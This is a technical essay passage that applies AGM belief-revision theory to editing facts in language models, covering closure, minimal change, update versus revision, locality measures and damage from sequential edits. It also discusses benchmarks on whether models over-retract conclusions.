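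Akyürek and colleagues' deductive closure training, or DCT, covers more kinds of inference. They call a model coherent if the statements it considers probable are compatible, and complete if it also considers their consequences probable. These properties correspond to the AGM postulates of consistency and closure. DCT works as follows:

1. The model starts with a seed statement and writes other statements that the seed implies or contradicts.
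2. It estimates how likely each statement is to be true. The procedure then chooses the most probable combination of truth values that respects the implications and contradictions.
3. The model trains on the statements that came out true.

Let tⱼ be the truth value, true or false, of statement rⱼ, and let T be a combination of these values. The second step chooses

T* = argmax c(T) · ∏ p(tⱼ | rⱼ)

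where c(T) is 1 if the combination is consistent and 0 otherwise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives a probability of 0.8 to "Meiji was the first emperor of modern Japan" and 0.3 to "Meiji was the last Japanese emperor". The two cannot both be true. Accepting only the first scores 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, while rejecting both scores 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, and accepting only the second scores 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. The model's confidence therefore serves as a selection function. When a developer uses DCT for an edit, the seed counts as true from the start, as the success postulate requires.

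The table compares the best version of DCT on each test with a simpler approach, all on Llama 2.

| Test | Simpler approach | DCT |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictory pairs judged both true | 34.4% (prompting) | 12.0% |
| Multi-hop questions right after 10 edits | 0.7% (training on the edits) | 41.7% |
| Multi-hop questions right after 1,000 edits | 4.1% (training on the edits) | 15.4% |
| Naming the child after training on "the child's parent is …" | 2.2% (training on the facts) | 48.3% |
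| Naming a person after training on "the person is …" | 3.7% (training on the facts) | 10.7% |

DCT helped on every test but left the model's beliefs far from closed under inference. It also generated only the direct consequences of each seed.

Learning more consequences may not make a model easier to edit. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, studied training methods that overcome the reversal curse and found signs that models still store the two directions of a fact separately. If DCT works in a similar way, it adds sentences to the belief base without connecting them. Editing one sentence would then leave the others in place, and an unlearning method would have more of them to remove.

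A developer can instead train the model to make the inference itself. Models trained with the method in *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) answer two-hop questions about as accurately as a model that writes out its reasoning. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, built models called Baton that pass the result of the first step back through the network for a second. Two of the three versions learned to answer two-hop questions almost perfectly when trained only on the answers, even if the intermediate name had never appeared in a two-hop example. When trained to predict every token, as language models normally are, they got better at these questions and then worse, although they still recalled both facts needed for the answer.

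### Why rational beliefs may not be closed

So far, missing consequences look like failures of reasoning. But there is a principled reason to reject closure even for a perfect reasoner. According to what the philosopher Richard Foley called the Lockean thesis, it is rational to believe a sentence if its probability is high enough. For a threshold λ above 1/2, the agent's beliefs are

B = {p : P(p) ≥ λ}

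Suppose a lottery has four tickets, exactly one of which will win, and λ is 0.75. The agent believes that ticket 1 will lose, since this is true in three of four equally likely worlds. For the same reason, it believes that ticket 4 will lose. But the probability that both will lose is 0.5, so it does not believe the conjunction. It believes that each of the four tickets will lose, though one must win. Henry Kyburg's lottery paradox uses more tickets to create the same problem for thresholds arbitrarily close to 1.

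Makinson described a similar problem, the preface paradox, in 1965. An author believes every claim in her book but writes in the preface that it surely contains mistakes. If the book makes 300 independent claims and she is 99 percent sure of each, the probability that all are true is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. She seems rational, although her beliefs cannot all be true.

Flaminio, Godo and colleagues (2025), in *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change*, worked out exactly when threshold beliefs are closed. They assume a finite number of worlds, each with a probability above zero. Some threshold between 1/2 and 1 then gives a closed set of beliefs that goes beyond logical truths exactly when the probabilities have a "step". This means that some world ω is more probable than all the less probable worlds together:

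P(ω) > Σ P(ω′) > 0, where the sum runs over all worlds ω′ with P(ω′) < P(ω)

For example, four worlds with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3, 0.05 and 0.05 have two steps, because 0.6 is more than the other three combined (0.4) and 0.3 is more than the last two combined (0.1). With a threshold of 0.9, the agent believes whatever is true in the two most likely worlds, and these beliefs are closed. Closure fails with a threshold of 0.65, because the agent believes two sentences but not their conjunction. Each sentence is true only in the most likely world and one of the two least likely, so it has a probability of 0.65. Their conjunction is true only in the most likely world, so it has a probability of 0.6. Four equally likely worlds have no steps.

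Closure also requires great confidence when an agent leaves many questions open. If its beliefs taken together are true in n worlds, their joint probability must exceed n/(n + 1). An agent that leaves 20 independent yes-or-no questions open has more than a million such worlds, so the chance that at least one of its beliefs is false must be less than one in a million. No language model's factual knowledge is likely to be that reliable.

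However, this defence covers only some of the failures. If p implies q, then q is at least as probable as p, so threshold beliefs are always closed under inferences from a single premise. A model that believes a fact but not its reversal or paraphrase therefore fails even on the threshold view. A missing two-hop consequence can be consistent with that view, but only if the premises are uncertain. The probability of "p and q" is at least P(p) + P(q) − 1, so if two facts each have a probability of 0.997, their consequence has a probability of at least 0.994. If Opus 4.5's accuracy on single facts is a fair guide to its confidence in them, uncertainty cannot explain why it got most two-fact questions wrong when it had to answer immediately.

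### What AGM theory loses without closure

The proof of recovery uses closure twice. It first assumes that an agent who believes q also believes p→q, a conditional that a language model may never have formed. An agent with threshold beliefs does accept this conditional, because it follows from q alone. But the proof then derives q from p and p→q together, and this step can fail for such an agent. In the lottery, let p be "ticket 4 will lose" and q be "tickets 1 and 4 will both lose". Both p and p→q have a probability of 0.75, while q has a probability of 0.5.

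Without closure, the success postulate for contraction also splits into two requirements, that the agent not believe c and that its beliefs not imply c. These are equivalent in a closed belief set. Without closure, an agent can believe h, f and r, which together imply c, but not believe c, and this may even be rational. If it gives each premise a probability of 0.9, the probability of c can be as low as 0.7, which is below a belief threshold of 0.8. A tester who wants to know whether the model believes c should ask about c, because a model can fail the test of deep unlearning after it has stopped believing c.

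An AGM agent that gives up c must also have given up h, f or r, because together they entail c. A language model can stop asserting c and keep all three, so the loss of a conclusion doesn't show that the model has lost any of its grounds. Similarly, a model that misses a new consequence of an edited fact may still have accepted the fact.

A weaker form of the consistency postulate still applies. A model that gives a thousand answers that cannot all be true may merely be fallible, like the author in the preface paradox. But p and ¬p cannot both have a probability above 1/2, so a model that firmly asserts both is incoherent on either theory. Flaminio and colleagues show that, for one way of revising threshold beliefs, success, inclusion and extensionality always hold, while closure, consistency and vacuity can fail.

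### Comparing edited facts with unedited ones

A fairer test of an edit would require only the inferences that the model reliably makes from comparable facts. For each kind of inference, the tester measures how often the model draws the right consequence from unedited facts, u, and from edited facts that it states correctly, e. If guessing would succeed at a rate g, the edit's relative score is

R = (e − g) / (u − g)

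A score near 1 means the model uses the edited facts about as well as its other knowledge. The tester should leave out inferences with low u, since failure on them is weak evidence about the edit.

The test also needs new facts about invented people, inserted by the same method. These facts contradict nothing the model believed, so a poor score on them points to a problem with adding facts. If the model does well on added facts but badly on replaced ones, the old beliefs are the more likely cause. The numbers in this table are invented, for a hypothetical test with 200 questions for each rate and almost no chance of guessing correctly.

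| Inference | Unedited facts | Added facts | Replaced facts, new consequence | Replaced facts, old consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal, with reasoning | 93% | 90% | 88% | 34% |
| Two facts, answered at once | 30% | 6% | 5% | 12% |
| Two facts, with reasoning | 95% | 90% | 57% | 36% |

If the tester requires u to be at least 90 percent, the second row does not count. Under a strict test of closure, the 5 percent would have been a serious failure of the edit, even though the model usually fails on unedited facts too.

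In the third row, the relative score is 90/95 = 0.95 for added facts but only 57/95 = 0.60 for replaced ones. The 33-point difference between 90 and 57 is about eight times its standard error, so chance is a very poor explanation. The model also gives the old consequence 36 percent of the time. The editing method evidently adds new facts well but often fails to remove the old ones.

The first row has a much better relative score, 88/93 = 0.95, but some of the model's answers contradict each other. For reversal, the new and old consequences answer different questions, so the model can name Wyatt both when asked for Daniel's child and when asked for Xavier's. Since it gives the new consequence for 88 percent of the edits and the old one for 34 percent, it must give both for at least 22 percent. A test that scored only new consequences would miss these contradictions.

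The comparison is reliable only if the edited and unedited facts are similar, for example in how well known they are. Calderon and colleagues found that, without reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro recalled 84.6 percent of the facts it had encoded from popular Wikipedia pages but 63.3 percent of those from obscure ones. Edits to obscure facts would therefore look worse than they are if compared with famous unedited facts. The tester should also measure the unedited facts in the edited model, to avoid mistaking general damage to its reasoning for a surviving belief. If the model reasons much worse after the edit, the tester should score that damage separately, because a low u would otherwise make the edit look better.

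The relative test is unsuitable for judging whether private or dangerous information is safe from an attacker, who may draw conclusions that the model cannot. Its results also apply only to the conditions of the test. A model may miss a consequence when it answers at once but find it when allowed to reason, so the tester would have to measure both the edited and the unedited facts again.

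## What counts as a minimal change?

An edited model that draws every consequence of a new fact may still have changed far more than it had to. The principle of minimal change rules this out but doesn't specify what to minimize. Logicians and editing researchers have at least five answers, which can conflict.

The following example is adapted from *Beliefs, Belief Revision, and Splitting Languages* (Parikh, 1999). A parent believes that her children, Vikram and Uma, have gone to a film together. She therefore believes that Vikram is out (¬v), that Uma is out (¬u), and that either both are at home or neither is (v↔u). Then she finds Uma at home. She has to give up ¬u, and also either ¬v or v↔u, because those two together imply ¬u.

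| What should be as small as possible | What the parent should conclude |
|---|---|
| The number of beliefs lost | Either, since she loses two of the three beliefs both ways |
| The value of the beliefs lost | Both children are at home, if she values v↔u more than ¬v |
| The distance to the nearest possible world | Vikram is still out, since only Uma's whereabouts then differ from what she believed |
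| The change in weights, if she were a language model | It depends on how the model stores the three beliefs |
| The change in answers | It depends on the questions, but Vikram is still out if a tester asks only where each child is |

The second row applies epistemic entrenchment. The third follows Dalal (1988), whose method moves the agent to the worlds that differ from its old ones in the fewest basic facts. The result depends on which facts count as basic. As Parikh points out, the parent could instead describe the situation by whether the children are together and whether Uma is at home. The world with both at home then differs from her old beliefs in one fact, and the world with Vikram still out differs in two. Editing researchers make a similar choice when they decide which triplets to count.

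ROME and its relatives do not simply minimize the change in weights either. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, give the common form of these methods, which choose the change Δ to a weight matrix W that minimizes

Σ ‖(W + Δ)kᵢ − mᵢ‖² + λ Σ ‖Δkⱼ‖²

The first sum runs over the edited facts, where kᵢ represents the subject and mᵢ is the output that would produce the new answer. The second measures how much the layer's output changes on a sample of other text, not how large Δ is, and λ determines how much this second sum counts.

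### Beliefs on unrelated subjects

Parikh wanted to exclude the "amnesic" revision that keeps only the new sentence. If he turns out to be wrong about where his children are, he argues, this should not affect his beliefs about an election in India. Suppose that an agent's beliefs are K = Cn({a, b}), where a and b have no basic sentences in common. If the new sentence p uses only the vocabulary of a, Parikh's axiom requires that

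K∗p = (Cn({a}) ∗′ p) + b

where ∗′ is revision within that vocabulary. The agent revises a and leaves b alone. For example, someone who believes that Barbara is rich and Susan is beautiful, and then meets Susan and changes his mind about her, should still believe that Barbara is rich. He might have to reconsider if he believed that Barbara made her money as Susan's modelling agent.

Parikh proved that every belief set has a single finest division into unrelated subjects, and that some revisions satisfy both his axiom and the six basic AGM postulates. In *Parallel interpolation, splitting, and relevance*, Kourousias and Makinson extended the first result to infinite languages. Partial meet revision can violate Parikh's axiom, but they showed how to modify AGM operations to satisfy it.

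The axiom gives an odd result for the invented family. The belief set Cn({h, f, r}) equals Cn({h, f, c}), so h, f and c count as three unrelated subjects. An agent that learns ¬c must then keep both facts about Xavier and reject the rule, although people usually give up single facts before general rules. The belief set does not record that the agent inferred c from the other beliefs, so the axiom cannot take this into account. A tester could avoid the problem by treating the rule as fixed, as Wu and colleagues do.

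Parikh's axiom implies that the order of two revisions does not affect the result when the beliefs are unrelated. Konstantinos Georgatos suggested the stronger condition that revising by both sentences at once should also give the same result. A developer can test for these conditions by making two unrelated edits in one order, in the other order, and together, then comparing the three models. However, Williams and her co-authors prove that the Darwiche–Pearl postulates are inconsistent with Parikh's axiom, so a tester cannot require both the postulates and the axiom in every case.

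### What the change represents

The computer scientists Friedman and Halpern, in *Belief Revision*, object to judging postulates by whether they sound reasonable. They argue that a theorist must first say what it means for the agent to believe something and what status the new information has. If observations come from reliable sensors, the agent knows whatever it observes, so it can never observe p and later ¬p. In that case, it would make no sense to test a model by making an edit and then reversing it. If observations can be wrong, the agent has to weigh them against its existing beliefs, and even the success postulate can fail. For example, a scientist who believes that heavy objects fall faster will probably not abandon that belief after dropping two books from the tower of Pisa once.

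They also question the assumption that learning something one already believes changes nothing. Suppose an agent believes p and q, but q more firmly. If it learns that they are not both true, it gives up p. But if someone first confirms p, the agent may come to hold p more firmly than q, and then give up q instead. So in the check that makes the same edit twice, the second edit should leave the model's answers as they were, but it may reasonably make the new fact harder to dislodge.

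Another example, from Darwiche and Pearl, shows that a change that is small by one measure can be large by another. An agent sees a strange animal and believes it is a bird, then sees that it is red. An expert then says it is a mammal. Craig Boutilier's revision method changes the agent's ranking of possible worlds as little as possible, and as a result the agent no longer believes the animal is red.

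### Correcting an error and recording a change

An edit request usually leaves out whether the old fact was wrong or is out of date. In *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it*, Katsuno and Mendelzon (1992) use "revision" only for adjusting beliefs to new information about an unchanging world. They use "update" for adjusting beliefs when the world changes, as when a company raises an employee's salary, and argue that update needs drastically different postulates.

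*Relevance in Belief Update* (Aravanis, 2021) works through their best-known example. Someone looks into a dim room and sees that either a book or a magazine is on the table, but not both. She tells a robot to make sure that the book is on the floor, and it does. "The book is not on the table" contradicts nothing she believed, so by vacuity she should simply add it. She would then conclude that the magazine is on the table. But if the book was on the table at first, the table is now empty.

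Update avoids this by changing each possible world separately. Let [K] be the worlds in which all the agent's beliefs are true, and N(w, p) the worlds nearest to w in which p is true. Then the update K⋄p is defined by

[K⋄p] = ⋃ N(w, p), taken over all w in [K]

If only the book was on the table, the nearest world with the book on the floor has an empty table. If only the magazine was on the table, nothing needs to change. The agent should therefore believe that the book is on the floor and leave the magazine's location open. AGM revision instead picks the worlds nearest to K as a whole, which here means the only world with the book on the floor that she already considered possible.

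Update cannot repair inconsistent beliefs, because they leave no possible world to change, so a model that asserts both the old and new answers needs a revision. Aravanis also shows that Katsuno and Mendelzon's postulates still allow the magazine to jump onto the table. He adds a version of Parikh's axiom, under which the parts of a world that are irrelevant to the new information stay the same. Because an action can have side effects, he adjusts the condition to allow for causes. Editing researchers face the same conflict between locality and ripple effects.

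A new head of state calls for an update. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* illustrates its reliability measure with an edit that names Claudia Sheinbaum as president of Mexico. The edited model should stop believing that Andrés Manuel López Obrador is president but still believe that he was president in 2020. If it treated the edit as the correction of an error, it might conclude that he never held the office. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* uses a test that fails any answer containing the old name. Such a test would penalize the correct statement that Sheinbaum succeeded López Obrador.

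Dating the facts removes much of the difficulty. Friedman and Halpern, in *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems Part II*, point out that revision requires only that the sentences describing the world keep their truth values, even if the world changes. "López Obrador was president in 2020" stays true after he leaves office, unlike "López Obrador is president." They show that if every sentence includes a time, update comes very close to AGM revision. A tester who wants to use the AGM postulates on real changes should therefore ask about dated facts. Invented edits need a similar clarification, because a model edited to put the Space Needle in Paris may conclude either that someone moved it or that it was never in Seattle, and the two conclusions have different consequences.

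### Specificity on neighbouring facts

Editing researchers mostly measure unwanted change through answers. Specificity is another name for locality, and Liu and colleagues describe two common tests of it:

- The tester asks an unrelated question, such as who played Desmond Doss's father in *Hacksaw Ridge*, and compares the model's answer with the one in the data set.
- The tester asks about a neighbouring fact. After an edit that moves Watts Humphrey from the Illinois Institute of Technology to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the question might be where Mike, another employee of the Illinois institute, works. The model passes if it still finds the Illinois institute more probable than the Massachusetts one.

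The first test assumes that the model gave the listed answer before the edit. Liu and colleagues asked an unedited eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model 2,000 questions from ZsRE, a widely used data set, and its answers agreed with the listed ones only about 33 percent of the time. Even then, the exact wording matched in only 0.5 percent of cases. A more lenient score gives credit for each token of the listed answer that the model predicts after seeing the previous ones. This score hardly measures knowledge, because the model scored 40.6 percent on the questions it got right and 37.6 percent on those it got wrong. The second test is too easy to pass because it does not detect a shift towards a third answer.

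Liu and colleagues recommend comparing the model with its earlier self. If P and P′ are the probabilities it gives to each possible next token y before and after the edit, the simplest measure is

D = Σ P(y) · ln(P(y) / P′(y))

Suppose the model's probabilities for two answers shift from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.6 and 0.4. Its preferred answer is the same, so an accuracy test shows no change, but D is about 0.23. Measures of this kind tracked λ, the weight an editing method gives to preserving other knowledge, much better than the usual ones. However, they count every change as damage, including ripple effects that the edit requires. They are also stricter than AGM theory, which ignores changes in confidence that leave the agent's beliefs the same. D also covers only the first token of the answer.

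### Damage after many edits

Changes too small to notice after one edit can add up. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) made 10,000 edits one after another with MEMIT and AlphaEdit. AlphaEdit did much better, but both methods failed after 2,000 edits, with sharp declines in edit success and general language ability. Editing still worked at 10,000 when the researchers made all the edits together. If most of the edits concerned unrelated subjects, this result violates Georgatos's condition. The AGM postulates do not rule it out, because superexpansion and subexpansion exclude nothing when the second edit contradicts what the model believes after the first.

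The size of each edit also matters. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) tested up to 4,000 short factual edits and found that earlier methods deteriorated, while its own method, MOSE, preserved the model's general abilities. *ManiEdit* (2026) tried MOSE on longer, free-text edits to a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The model's accuracy on three language tasks fell substantially within 200 edits and was near zero by 500. With two other methods, accuracy collapsed within 100 edits, and only the paper's own method kept it close to its original level.

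Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, trace such collapses to the few directions in which each weight matrix amplifies its input most. General abilities depend heavily on these directions, and repeated edits gradually disrupt them. Protecting these directions preserved much more of the model's ability in tests of up to 20,000 edits. Other kinds of training can also avoid collapse. In *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026), models learned new facts through stories, in five batches. They forgot earlier batches only modestly, and their scores did not fall on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

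But an edited model can score well on exams and still be damaged in another way. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, tested whether 1,000 edits changed how a model treats documents about facts that nobody had edited. Each document either agreed with the model's remembered answer or gave a different one, which was sometimes correct. Anand ranked the model's decisions by how strongly it preferred one answer, measured the error rate within the top share, and averaged that rate over all possible shares. The table shows how much this average rose after the edits in a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model.

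| Change to the weights | MMLU accuracy | Rise in average error rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.75% | 0 |
| Random change of matching size | 62.50% | 0.005 |
| Cautious LoRA training | 62.75% | 0.107 |
| MEMIT | 60.50% | 0.102 |
| AlphaEdit | 27.50% | 0.164 |

The cautious LoRA edits left the exam score unchanged but caused the model to make many more errors about when to trust a document. The random change of equal size did almost no harm, so the size of a change in weights is a poor guide to the damage. The LoRA edits also made the model considerably worse at predicting ordinary text. But random changes that harmed text prediction about as much, and cut the exam score to 37.25 percent, raised the error rate on trusting documents by only 0.088.

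In AGM terms, the edits changed how the model would revise its beliefs in future, which is not part of a belief set. In a test where the model had to answer from a correct, an outdated and a misleading document together, its accuracy fell from 59.2 percent to 47.1 percent after the LoRA edits and to 45.4 percent after MEMIT. The test was deliberately difficult, and losses in everyday use may be smaller.

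Anand also applied the same 1,000 LoRA edits to a Mistral model in different orders, and the average error rate rose by anywhere from 0.047 to 0.149 depending on the order. Parikh's axiom requires that order make no difference for unrelated edits. Three of the five combinations of model and method that Anand tried, including AlphaEdit in the table, fell to the level of guessing on MMLU. In all these tests the edits succeeded and the usual locality scores looked normal, so a tester who checks only the edited facts and their neighbours could approve a badly damaged model.

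### Giving up too much

A model that gives up too many beliefs can lose conclusions that its other beliefs still support, so this isn't necessarily safer than giving up too few, even when the aim is to remove a belief. If the model has to answer a question about such a conclusion anyway, it replaces a justified answer with an unjustified one, which the inclusion postulate for contraction forbids. *AGM-Bench* found that models change too much, and minimum-cut unlearning is an attempt to avoid such losses in the weights.

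*Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction* measures this failure directly by withdrawing one ground for a conclusion. In its simplest task, choosing a candidate by priority or else by score, models often dropped an answer that was still justified. The table gives averages for ten open-weight models on this task and three harder ones. bAbI tests keeping track of changing situations, and FOLIO and ProofWriter test logical inference. The arrows show the effect of brief written reasoning.

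| Task | Right before the withdrawal | Right afterwards, answer should stay | Right afterwards, answer should change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a candidate | 100.0% | 46.7% → 74.5% | 93.1% → 91.8% |
| bAbI | 76.1% | 64.5% → 79.8% | 56.4% → 80.1% |
| FOLIO | 63.1% | 30.9% → 53.5% | 81.3% → 80.9% |
| ProofWriter | 52.7% | 28.6% → 41.2% | 42.3% → 58.4% |

Without reasoning, the models gave up too much on three of the four tasks, while on bAbI they were more likely to keep an answer they should have changed. The models also differed widely from one another, which the averages don't show. On the simplest task, Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) kept the justified answer 91.1 percent of the time, while Qwen3 (14 billion) kept it 17.1 percent of the time.

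In some of the written reasoning, models seemed to make this mistake by dropping a candidate entirely after the tester withdrew its priority, then choosing between the others. Telling models to review the remaining evidence raised accuracy by only 3.2 percentage points on average when the answer should stay the same. Training them on examples of the same task raised it by 31.5 to 53.2 points, depending on the task. But training on the simplest task alone raised accuracy on the others by only 2 to 6 points, so the models may have learned each task more than a general skill of revising beliefs.

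In all these results, the premises were in a prompt, and an instruction identified what to disregard. An edit to the weights comes with no such instruction and may also damage the remaining evidence. To test for the same failure in an edited model, a researcher could train a model on two independent reasons for a conclusion, remove one from the weights, and ask about the conclusion and the other reason. If the model still gives the other reason but no longer the conclusion, either the edit removed too much or the model failed to make the inference. Testing an unedited copy trained on only the remaining reason would help show which happened.
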